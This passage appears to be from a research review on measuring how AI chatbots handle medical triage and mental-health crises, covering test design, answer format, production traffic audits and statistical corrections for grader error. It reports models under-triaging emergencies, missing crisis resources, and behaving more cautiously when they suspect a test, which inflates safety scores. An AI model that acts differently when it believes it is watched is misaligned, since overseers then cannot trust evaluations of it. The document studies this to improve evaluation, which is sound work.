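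| Emergencies | Responses | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 | 87.5% |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 | 15.6% |
| Four textbook emergencies | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| All six | 192 | 33 | 17.2% |
| All except asthma | 160 | 5 | 3.1% |

Without the asthma case, the rate on clinician-written emergencies is lower than the 5.5% on model-written ones. The pooled rates are rough, because the researchers ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the others and OpenAI may have changed the product in between. Still, the tenfold gap depends on a single scenario, so it is weak evidence of who writes harder tests.

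The studies also differ in specialty. Ramaswamy and colleagues included eight psychiatric scenarios, but the emergency department was not the only acceptable answer in any of them, so there is no clinician-written psychiatric emergency to compare with the model-written ones. Among the psychiatric cases with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 1 of 64 responses. The studies also used different prompts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only ChatGPT Health, while the other study tested 15 chatbots.

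The tests also differed in how much information they included. The psychiatric generator had to include facts that justified the level of urgency. In the asthma case, the target had to infer the danger from a patient who had used an inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief but could still speak in full sentences. More facts did not always help. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the diabetic patient in 5 of 16 responses when given the test results and in none of 16 without them. Its explanations described the results as mild or reassuring.

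The same study has a more worrying result on suicide. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner when a user describes thoughts of self-harm, but it did so in only 41 of 224 responses to seven scenarios about suicidal users. For one user who had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario omitted test results and in none of the 16 when it included them. A test set with only one of these versions would have shown either perfect performance or total failure, whether a person or a model had written it.

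To compare human-written and model-written tests fairly, researchers would give clinicians and a generator model the same specification, including the illness, its severity and the facts the patient reveals. They would then run the same target models on both sets of tests with the same prompt.

### The dispute over answer format

The ChatGPT Health study used an exam-style prompt. The product had to explain its view in at most 150 words, choose a letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question. A reviewer suggested letting it answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format but acknowledged that open-ended advice might be more hedged. They also argued that their vignettes were complete and clear, so the product would probably do no better with real users.

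An OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect typical use because the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of people had access and that the company was still working on safety. The point about typical use is a good reason not to treat 51.6% as a real-world rate, but it does not show that follow-up questions would have caught the asthma case.

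In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested how format affected five models. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. Each model answered an asthma case 25 times when required to choose a letter and 25 times in free text.

| Target | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
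|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Across 17 scenarios, patient-style messages with free answers raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues still conclude that requiring a letter answer is the main cause of the failures. A check with the original study's prompts, which also required a letter, makes that doubtful. GPT-5.2 correctly chose the emergency department for all 16 variants of both the asthma and the diabetes case. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score in the table above, did so for only 7 asthma and 9 diabetes variants. Requiring a letter can cause failures, but which models fail depends on the rest of the wording.

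Models can also score worse in free text. In AcuityBench, under-triage doubled when models wrote ordinary replies instead of choosing from a list. AcuityBench and the asthma study used different cases and rubrics, and in the asthma study two language models judged each reply by its main recommendation.

A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), used 60 vignettes reconstructed from the original study and rewritten in everyday language. Free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 16.7 points, but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's by 10 points and Qwen3-8B's by 6.7, although the Qwen3-8B difference could be chance.

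The follow-up also used a simple classifier to examine the models' internal activity. The classifier could predict from activity on the case text whether emergency care was an accepted answer, about equally well under both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its answer letter. This fits the behaviour of ChatGPT Health, which sometimes named the warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and then recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours.

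### Both sources on one scale

The triage study *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it ran the same models on both sources with the same prompts and urgency scale. It used 425 nurse–patient conversations that models had generated from real emergency records and 50 that two emergency clinicians had written. Six models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels at several points in the conversation.

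The table shows their agreement with the reference level after the full conversation, measured by a kappa in which each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two levels.

| Target | Model-generated | Clinician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
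| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Here the human-written cases were easier for every model, the opposite of the DROP result. This held at all five points in the conversation. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 50 clinician-written conversations. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.23 to 0.71. Gemma 4 31B ranked first and GPT-5.5 last on both sources, but the order of the four models between them differed.

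The generated conversations seem to have included the details that justified the levels in the records, so omissions probably don't explain the lower agreement. Three emergency clinicians, all co-authors of the study, read 50 of the conversations and matched the reference levels almost perfectly, with weighted kappas of 0.89 to 0.94. Another possible explanation is that clinicians who invent a patient choose a clearer example than the patients who actually arrive at a hospital. In that case, where the facts came from would matter more than who turned them into a conversation.

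In both test sets, all six models under-triaged patients at the most urgent level, who need immediate life-saving treatment, so a developer would have found that weakness with either set. It is harder to tell which set made the weakness look worse, because the kappas cover all five levels and the clinicians wrote only eight conversations at the most urgent level, compared with 85 in the generated set.

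### When the target suspects a test

A model-written crisis could also mislead by looking like a test. The simulated users in early versions of VERA-MH, for example, were overly polite, which could reveal to the target model that it was being tested. If the target then takes extra care, its score will overstate how well it behaves with real users. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation rather than real use. Sometimes the model states this suspicion in its reasoning, where researchers can count it.

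Recognising a test seems to change models' behaviour more on harmful prompts than on benign ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), researchers told four models, in six languages, that a conversation was a formal safety evaluation. This shifted the models' behaviour by 13.8 points on harmful prompts and 3.9 on benign ones. Telling them only that the service logged their responses shifted it by 2.5 and 0.4 points. In a mixed test set, recognition would therefore distort the harmful cases most. But the researchers announced the test, so the models did not have to recognise it themselves.

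*SayDo* (2026) measured how often models that control robots suspected, without being prompted, that they were being tested. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of those with a single turn and 6% of those in which they controlled a robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

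If suspicion caused that whole difference and arose in 19% of episodes, it would lower the measured unsafe rate from 39% to about 36%. That distortion is modest, but a model that always suspected a test would score 24%. Suspicion may not be the cause, since an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion also doesn't guarantee caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

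Other evidence on whether suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted suspicious thoughts into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that suspicion made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Refusals are a poor guide to how well a model handles crisis conversations, where a refusal can itself be a bad answer. Counting written suspicions may also miss part of the problem, because in another experiment, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

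It is less clear whether models recognize tests more often as the stakes rise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to expect this. Many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. The argument is weaker for mental health, because people do tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts. The *SayDo* figures cover only hazardous tasks, so they cannot settle the question.

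A direct comparison would have a clinician and a generator each write mild and severe versions of the same conversation, then count how often the target flags each version as a possible test. If the rate rose with severity in both sets, better writing could not fix the problem. If it rose only in the generated set, the contrived text would be the cause.

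## Deployed systems: measuring crises that are rare in real traffic

Developers can use real conversations to check synthetic ones, and perhaps to replace them, because real users are not playing a part and their messages rarely look like a test. But very few real conversations involve a crisis, and developers have to find those few first, usually with another language model.

### Three measures of one improvement

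The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported three measures of how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses.

| Topic | Real traffic | Hard automated test | Expert ratings |
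|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 61% fewer (from 23% to 9%) | 52% fewer |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 89% fewer (from 73% to 8%) | 39% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% fewer | 94% fewer (from 50% to 3%) | 42% fewer |

OpenAI published the test results as compliance rates, such as 91% for self-harm, up from 77%.

The columns are hard to compare. The first two measure the change from the August version of GPT-5, while the experts compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. For self-harm, the traffic figure also reflects other safeguards OpenAI added to ChatGPT around the same time. OpenAI does not give the failure rate in traffic before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

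The experts' 71–77% agreement with one another is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not report what share of responses the experts considered undesirable. If the share was half, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, but if it was a fifth, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

For its automated tests, OpenAI deliberately picked conversations that were likely to draw out bad responses, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 9% error rate therefore does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users.

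OpenAI built its tests around cases that existing models had handled badly. Picking cases this way tends to collect wrong labels, as the benchmark audits found, and it can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each fail independently in 5% of 10,000 conversations. On a test of the old model's 500 failures, the old model fails every time and the new one about 5% of the time, although neither is better. OpenAI's tests were less extreme, since the August GPT-5 passed 27% of the psychosis conversations and 77% of the self-harm ones. But the psychosis test, on which it did worst, also shows a much larger improvement than real traffic does.

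### Failures per hard prompt and per ordinary message

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report both kinds of failure rate for four OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The table shows their results for self-harm.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Real traffic, per 100,000 responses | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

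From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell by 82% on the hard prompts but by only a third in real traffic. GPT-5.4's rate on the hard prompts is about 350 times its rate in traffic, largely because the traffic figure covers all conversations, including those about unrelated topics such as recipes and homework.

A fairer comparison would count only the conversations where self-harm comes up. In its 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If all 3.7 failures per 100,000 responses followed such messages, GPT-5.4 would fail about 7% of the time, which is hard to believe because it is more than five times the model's failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty. The two estimates come from different periods and different parts of ChatGPT's traffic, and some failures may involve users who show no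 sign of suicidal thoughts. Some may also be false alarms. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 10 responses in 100,000, so this grader's specificity must be higher, but most of its flags could still be wrong.

Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast a model's failures in real traffic before its release. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. This largely keeps models from recognising a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of these conversations as tests, the same share as for real traffic. It classified nearly all of the traditional tests, which mainly covered coding, maths and alignment, as tests.

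The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but for GPT-5.4's three mental-health categories, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 failures per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 32.1.

Even very large samples contain few severe failures. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 responses contains about 26 self-harm failures, too few to break down by severity or type of user. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

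### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 150 of 100,000 conversations involve a suicidal crisis, the same share OpenAI estimates for users. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 135 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 999 of the other 99,850 conversations, so only about 12% of its flags are correct.

| Specificity | Crises flagged | False alarms | Share of conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
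|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 135 | 999 | 1.13% | 12% |
| 99.5% | 135 | 499 | 0.63% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 135 | 100 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 135 | 10 | 0.15% | 93% |

In the first row, a developer who took the flagged share as the prevalence would get 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. If 1.13% of conversations are flagged, the estimated prevalence is 0.15% at a specificity of 99%, 0.26% at 99.1%, and 0.04% at 98.9%.

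Counting users instead of messages raises the false-alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and its errors are independent, then each week it will flag about 0.5% of harmless users who send 50 messages. That is more than three times OpenAI's estimate of the share of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. It does not publish the detector's sensitivity or specificity. If the 0.15% is the share of users the detector flagged, the specificity must be at least about 99.85%. Even at 99.9%, two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. The estimate also leaves out users who show no explicit signs, such as the widower who is giving away his dog.

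### Missed crises that no expert reads

Clinicians can't measure a detector's sensitivity by reading only the conversations it flags, though that is the natural way to check it. In the first row of the table, they would read 1,134 conversations and find 135 crises, but they would never see the other 15. The detector flagged every crisis they know about, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100% instead of 90%.

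Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises, for example, when doctors take biopsies mainly from patients with abnormal scans. Alonzo explains in a review that the share of positive results that are right is still accurate if the test result alone determines who gets verified. In that case, the clinicians' finding that 12% of the flags are right would be sound.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes. Experts check some of the flagged cases and some of the unflagged ones, and the correction scales up what they find in each group:

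flagged crises = all flagged conversations × share of crises among the flagged ones checked

missed crises = all unflagged conversations × share of crises among the unflagged ones checked

sensitivity = flagged crises / (flagged crises + missed crises).

The correction assumes that experts chose which cases to check based only on the detector's result. If they also chose some unflagged conversations because a user had complained, for instance, those conversations would probably contain more crises than the rest of the unflagged traffic, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low.

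The correction also needs a sample of unflagged conversations, and when crises are rare, a small sample is almost useless. If clinicians read a random 1,000 of the 98,866 unflagged conversations, there is an 86% chance that they find none of the 15 missed crises, in which case the corrected sensitivity is still 100%. If they find one, the formula scales it up to about 99 missed crises, and the corrected sensitivity drops to 58%. No possible result comes close to the true 90%. To find ten missed crises on average, clinicians would have to read about 66,000 conversations, or 2,200 hours of reading at two minutes each.

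The correction can be unstable even for much more common conditions. In an example from *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, doctors biopsied 40 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity of the scan was 57% if five of the 40 were ill, 77% if two were, and 100% if none were.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. Ash can refer users to a crisis line, and a separate classifier shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects suicide or self-harm risk.

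The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from each of two months in 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model judged each conversation four times. Two psychologists then read the conversations that this judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the judge had to flag a conversation | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
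| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Contained a real risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report them as 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those the judge flagged. Both denominators include many conversations with no risk. The three failures make up about 4% of the 80 conversations in which psychologists confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed.

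The psychologists read none of the 19,200 conversations that the judge had not flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound. If the judge misses the same indirect signs as Ash and its classifier, the worst failures are in that unread group. Even if the psychologists read a random 500 of those conversations and found no failures, there could still be more than 100 in the group. If the group contained only three failures, they would have to read about 12,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The stricter rule in December also excluded conversations on which the judge's verdict was uncertain, so the lack of failures that month is not clear evidence of improvement.

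The audit found cases a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had set up a code with Ash in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash on published test prompts and found much higher failure rates than in the audit. This does not show that the tests overestimate risk, because the researchers ran Ash without its classifier, and most of the tests counted harmful content, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. The highest rate they report for suicide and self-harm, 11%, is the share of 30 questions that Ash answered directly, and some of those questions were harmless, such as which state has the highest suicide rate.

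### What the 2026 system cards disclose

OpenAI now takes its hard prompts from real traffic and uses simulated users to produce the long conversations in its mental-health tests. It says the ambiguous self-harm conversations it used to test GPT-6 Astra are designed to mimic high-risk situations, but it does not say who wrote or labelled them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds forecasts from resampled real conversations. OpenAI predicted that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of responses. In 2025, it had estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If both figures covered the same category, there would be more bad responses than messages that could prompt them. The newer category may be broader, since OpenAI's mental-health tests also cover isolated delusions, or many of the labels may be wrong. OpenAI warns that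 they may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour.

OpenAI checks these simulations by comparing their failure rates with those in real traffic. The two rates typically differ by a factor of 1.2. But both rates come from the same kind of automated labelling. If the grader approves replies like the one to the widower in both sets, the rates will match and both will be too low.

Anthropic relies more on invented cases. It has described its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm as synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6 played the users in the longer conversations reported for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The suicide and self-harm score has a 14-point margin of error, which suggests only about 50 conversations. Anthropic has also had models take over real conversations partway through, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them.

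Anthropic's experts also read transcripts from the tests of Fable 5.1. They noticed that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, even in replies that discouraged it, so the company changed the instructions in its app. Expert review like this can reveal problems that a rubric misses. But Anthropic does not report how often the experts agreed with the grader on these conversations, and OpenAI does not report this for its mental-health tests either.

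In OpenAI's August 2026 test with simulated users, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses broke the company's self-harm policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model. But experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

The simulated users may be unrealistic, or the safeguards around ChatGPT may stop failures that the model would make without them. The detector may also miss failures that occur in real conversations. Clinicians could test the last explanation by reviewing real conversations that the detector did not flag, looking for the situations in which the model failed the simulated test.

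## Statistical correction: estimating the true failure rate from faulty labels

A developer who knows how often a grader is wrong can work backwards from the measured failure rate to the true one. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In an earlier example, a grader with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity gave a failure rate of 16%. The correction gives (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60 = 10%, which was the true rate. The algebra is exact, so the accuracy of the result depends on how accurately sensitivity and specificity are known.

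### Pooled error rates in the severe stratum

Suppose a grader flags 15% of a target's responses in the severe stratum. Over the whole test, the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, which gives a corrected failure rate of 0.12 / 0.87 = 13.8%. But in the severe stratum, the grader detects only 60% of the unsafe responses. Using that sensitivity and the same specificity, the corrected rate is 0.12 / 0.57 = 21.1%.

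The pooled correction moves the estimate the wrong way, so the developer would have done better to publish the raw 15%. With the pooled error rates, missed failures and false alarms cancel out at a failure rate of 23%. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber missed failures, so the formula lowers the measured 15%. With the stratum's own error rates, they cancel out at 7%. The measured 15% is above that, so missed failures outnumber false alarms and the formula raises the estimate.

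Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error in a paper on ranking AI agents, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. In the terms used here,

bias = [true rate × (stratum sensitivity − pooled sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (pooled specificity − stratum specificity)] / (pooled sensitivity + pooled specificity − 1).

In the example, this is 0.211 × (−0.30) / 0.87, or −7.3 points, which is the gap between 21.1% and 13.8%. A gap in specificity would shift the estimate almost four times as much as an equal gap in sensitivity, because 79% of the responses are safe. If the grader's specificity in severe cases were 93% instead of 97%, the true rate would be 15.1%, and the raw figure would happen to be right.

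Pooled correction sometimes moves an estimate in the right direction but not far enough. In the earlier test with 950 mild and 50 severe cases, it would raise the measured failure rate in the severe stratum from 16% to about 22%, while the true rate is 30%. It would get the overall rate exactly right, because the pooled error rates describe the whole test. A developer who checks the correction only against the overall rate would therefore miss the error in the severe stratum.

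Ameur and colleagues tested pooled correction on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. They gave it the grader's exact average error rates on the calibration data, so the only remaining flaw was that these averages did not fit each agent. The worst estimate was off by 24.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time on average, and none of the 250 runs ranked the four agents correctly. Sensitivity also varies widely outside simulations. The same paper cites an analysis of three graders of web-browsing agents whose sensitivity was 84–88% on the shortest third of the agents' runs and 18–48% on the longest.

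Running the grader several times and taking a majority vote can widen the gap between the cases it handles well and those it handles badly. If a grader catches 40% of the failures in a certain kind of case, and its runs are independent, a vote of three runs catches 35% and a vote of five catches 32%. Voting improves accuracy in cases where the grader is right more often than not.

### Uncertainty from the calibration set

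Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of responses that both experts and the grader have judged. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)².

Here p is the measured rate among n responses, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set has m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe responses. The published interval also adds one success and one failure to each calibration count and shifts the centre slightly. These adjustments make it more reliable in small samples.

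Suppose the 15% comes from 1,000 severe responses. In the calibration set, the grader flagged 12 of 20 unsafe severe responses and passed 97 of 100 safe ones. The corrected failure rate is 21.1%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. A developer who treated the two error rates as exact would report a narrower interval of 17% to 25%. More than half of the variance comes from the 20 unsafe calibration responses, so grading another 10,000 responses would barely narrow the interval.

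Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the bias was small.

The correction works poorly for very safe targets. If the grader flags 2% of responses and has a specificity of 97%, the formula gives a failure rate of about −1%, which Lee and colleagues round up to zero. The grader may also not be worth using. Lee and colleagues compare the corrected estimate with a simpler plan, in which experts judge the same number of random responses and the developer ignores the grader. With a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the corrected estimate is more precise only if the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%, even with an unlimited number of graded responses. None of the seven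 graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, beat the experts-only plan, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

The same method can correct a scale with several levels of severity, but it needs the probability of mistaking each level for each of the others, which means 12 probabilities for four levels. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented grader that avoids extreme ratings. The grader puts about 40 of 1,000 items in the lowest category, and the correction raises that to 54, when the true number is 50. A rare top level of severity would need enough expert labels of its own for this to work.

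### Correcting the average instead of the error rates

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Experts judge a random sample of the responses, and the developer adds the grader's average mistake in that sample to its average over the whole test:

true rate ≈ grader's rate on all responses + average of (expert verdict − grader's verdict) on the sample.

Each verdict is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Suppose the grader flags 15% of all severe responses. Experts read a random sample of 100 and judge 24 unsafe, while the grader flagged 18 of the same 100. The grader's rate is 6 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 15% + 6% = 21%. The experts' verdicts alone would have given 24%, but the grader flagged 18% of the sample and only 15% of all severe responses, which suggests that the sample contained more failures than usual.

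A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much the grader counts:

true rate ≈ experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the experts'. In this example it is about 0.7, which gives an estimated failure rate of 22%. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate relies only on the experts' labels, so in large samples PPI++ is never worse than using experts alone.

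Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic method has smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect grader that is better than chance. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of each set, or about 40 to 50 votes, for calibration. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals barely narrow down a rate that must lie between 0% and 100%.

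Prediction-powered inference requires a sample that resembles the responses it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that the method's estimate becomes biased when the calibration set and test set have different failure rates, while Rogan-Gladen remains correct as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Developers often collect extra failures for calibration because failures are rare, which makes the two failure rates differ. The table shows each method's average estimate for the severe stratum in the example, where the grader flags 15% and the true rate is 21.1%.

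| Responses the experts judged | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|
| Random severe responses | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Severe responses chosen so that half are unsafe | 21.1% | 33.5% |
| Random responses from the whole test, 6% of them unsafe | 13.8% | 12.8% |

The mistake in the last row is the most likely in practice, and both methods fail when it occurs. Using calibration responses from the stratum itself fixes both. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) develops this approach for the second method. The developer estimates each stratum's failure rate using expert labels from that stratum, then averages the rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the test. The accuracy of the result is limited by the labels in the smallest stratum, and a random sample of the whole test may include hardly any severe responses.

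Calibration data from one target model may also not fit another. Fiedler reports that Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on the biology questions, but Mistral Large's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, which produced the wrong ranking described earlier. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one calibration set for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The correction more than doubled the error because it divides by the slope (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). At Gemma's slope of 0.09, a one-point mistake in the grader's specificity can shift the corrected rate by about ten points.

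PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity, specificity and slope for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the slope is small or differs between models. For a severe stratum, these figures would have to be estimated from severe cases.

### Putting limits on the grader's error rates

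With few expert labels, an estimate of the grader's sensitivity can be implausibly high or low by chance and distort the corrected rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood to reduce this problem. The method considers only error rates within certain limits and finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed verdicts most probable. It uses both the small set that experts have judged and the large set that only the grader has judged.

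The expert labels determine the limits on the grader's error rates. If the grader caught 12 of 20 unsafe responses, the default setting restricts its sensitivity to a 75% credible interval, about 47% to 71%. More labels narrow the interval. In the stratified version, each stratum has its own failure rate, error rates and limits.

The researchers tested the method on SafeRLHF, a dataset of model responses with human safety labels, using Alpaca-7B as the target and Llama 3.3 70B as the grader. The method estimated the unsafe rate with a mean squared error about 9% lower than the best existing methods, and the stratified version's error was more than 30% lower when there were few expert labels. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the first gain is equivalent to having about 10% more labels and the second to about 40% more. These gains are useful but too small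 to make the estimate reliable for a stratum with only three labels.

The method reduces variance but adds some bias. If the limits exclude the true error rates, collecting more data will not remove the bias. When failures are rare, the limits on false alarms matter most. At a failure rate of 1%, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. In the severe stratum of the example, though, the more likely mistake is to take the limits from the whole test. Limits of 85% to 95% on sensitivity would exclude the true value of 60% and bring the estimate back to near 14%.

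The SafeRLHF experiment also used strata that would not isolate severe cases. It sorted responses into three groups by the grader's confidence and assigned more expert labels to the groups where confidence was low. This is efficient if the grader tends to be less confident when it is wrong. But a grader that classifies the widower's messages as only errands would probably pass the reply with high confidence, putting it in the group that experts check least.

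### Estimating the rate without a trusted reference

All of these methods need experts' verdicts. Other methods try to avoid that need by comparing several graders, without assuming that any one of them is right. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known version in 1979 to estimate the error rates of doctors whose records of the same patients differed.

The method starts with a provisional label for each response, such as the majority vote. It estimates each grader's sensitivity and specificity against those labels, then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe, giving more weight to the more accurate graders. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

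Estimating the true failure rate from faulty labels requires at least as many independent numbers as unknowns. When two graders judge the same responses, their verdicts can combine in four ways, and the shares of these combinations give three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates for each grader. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that adding a second population with a different failure rate can solve this. Two populations give six numbers, and there are also six unknowns if the graders' error rates are the same in both. A third grader solves it too, with seven numbers and seven unknowns in one population.

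The mild and severe strata have different failure rates, but they can serve as the two populations only if the graders are equally accurate in both, which is in doubt. If each stratum has its own grader error rates, there are ten unknowns and still only six numbers to estimate them from.

Both methods also assume that the graders' errors are independent given the true answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the Dawid–Skene method to predict which verdicts are wrong, states this assumption and notes that a panel whose members are all wrong shows no more disagreement than one whose members are all right.

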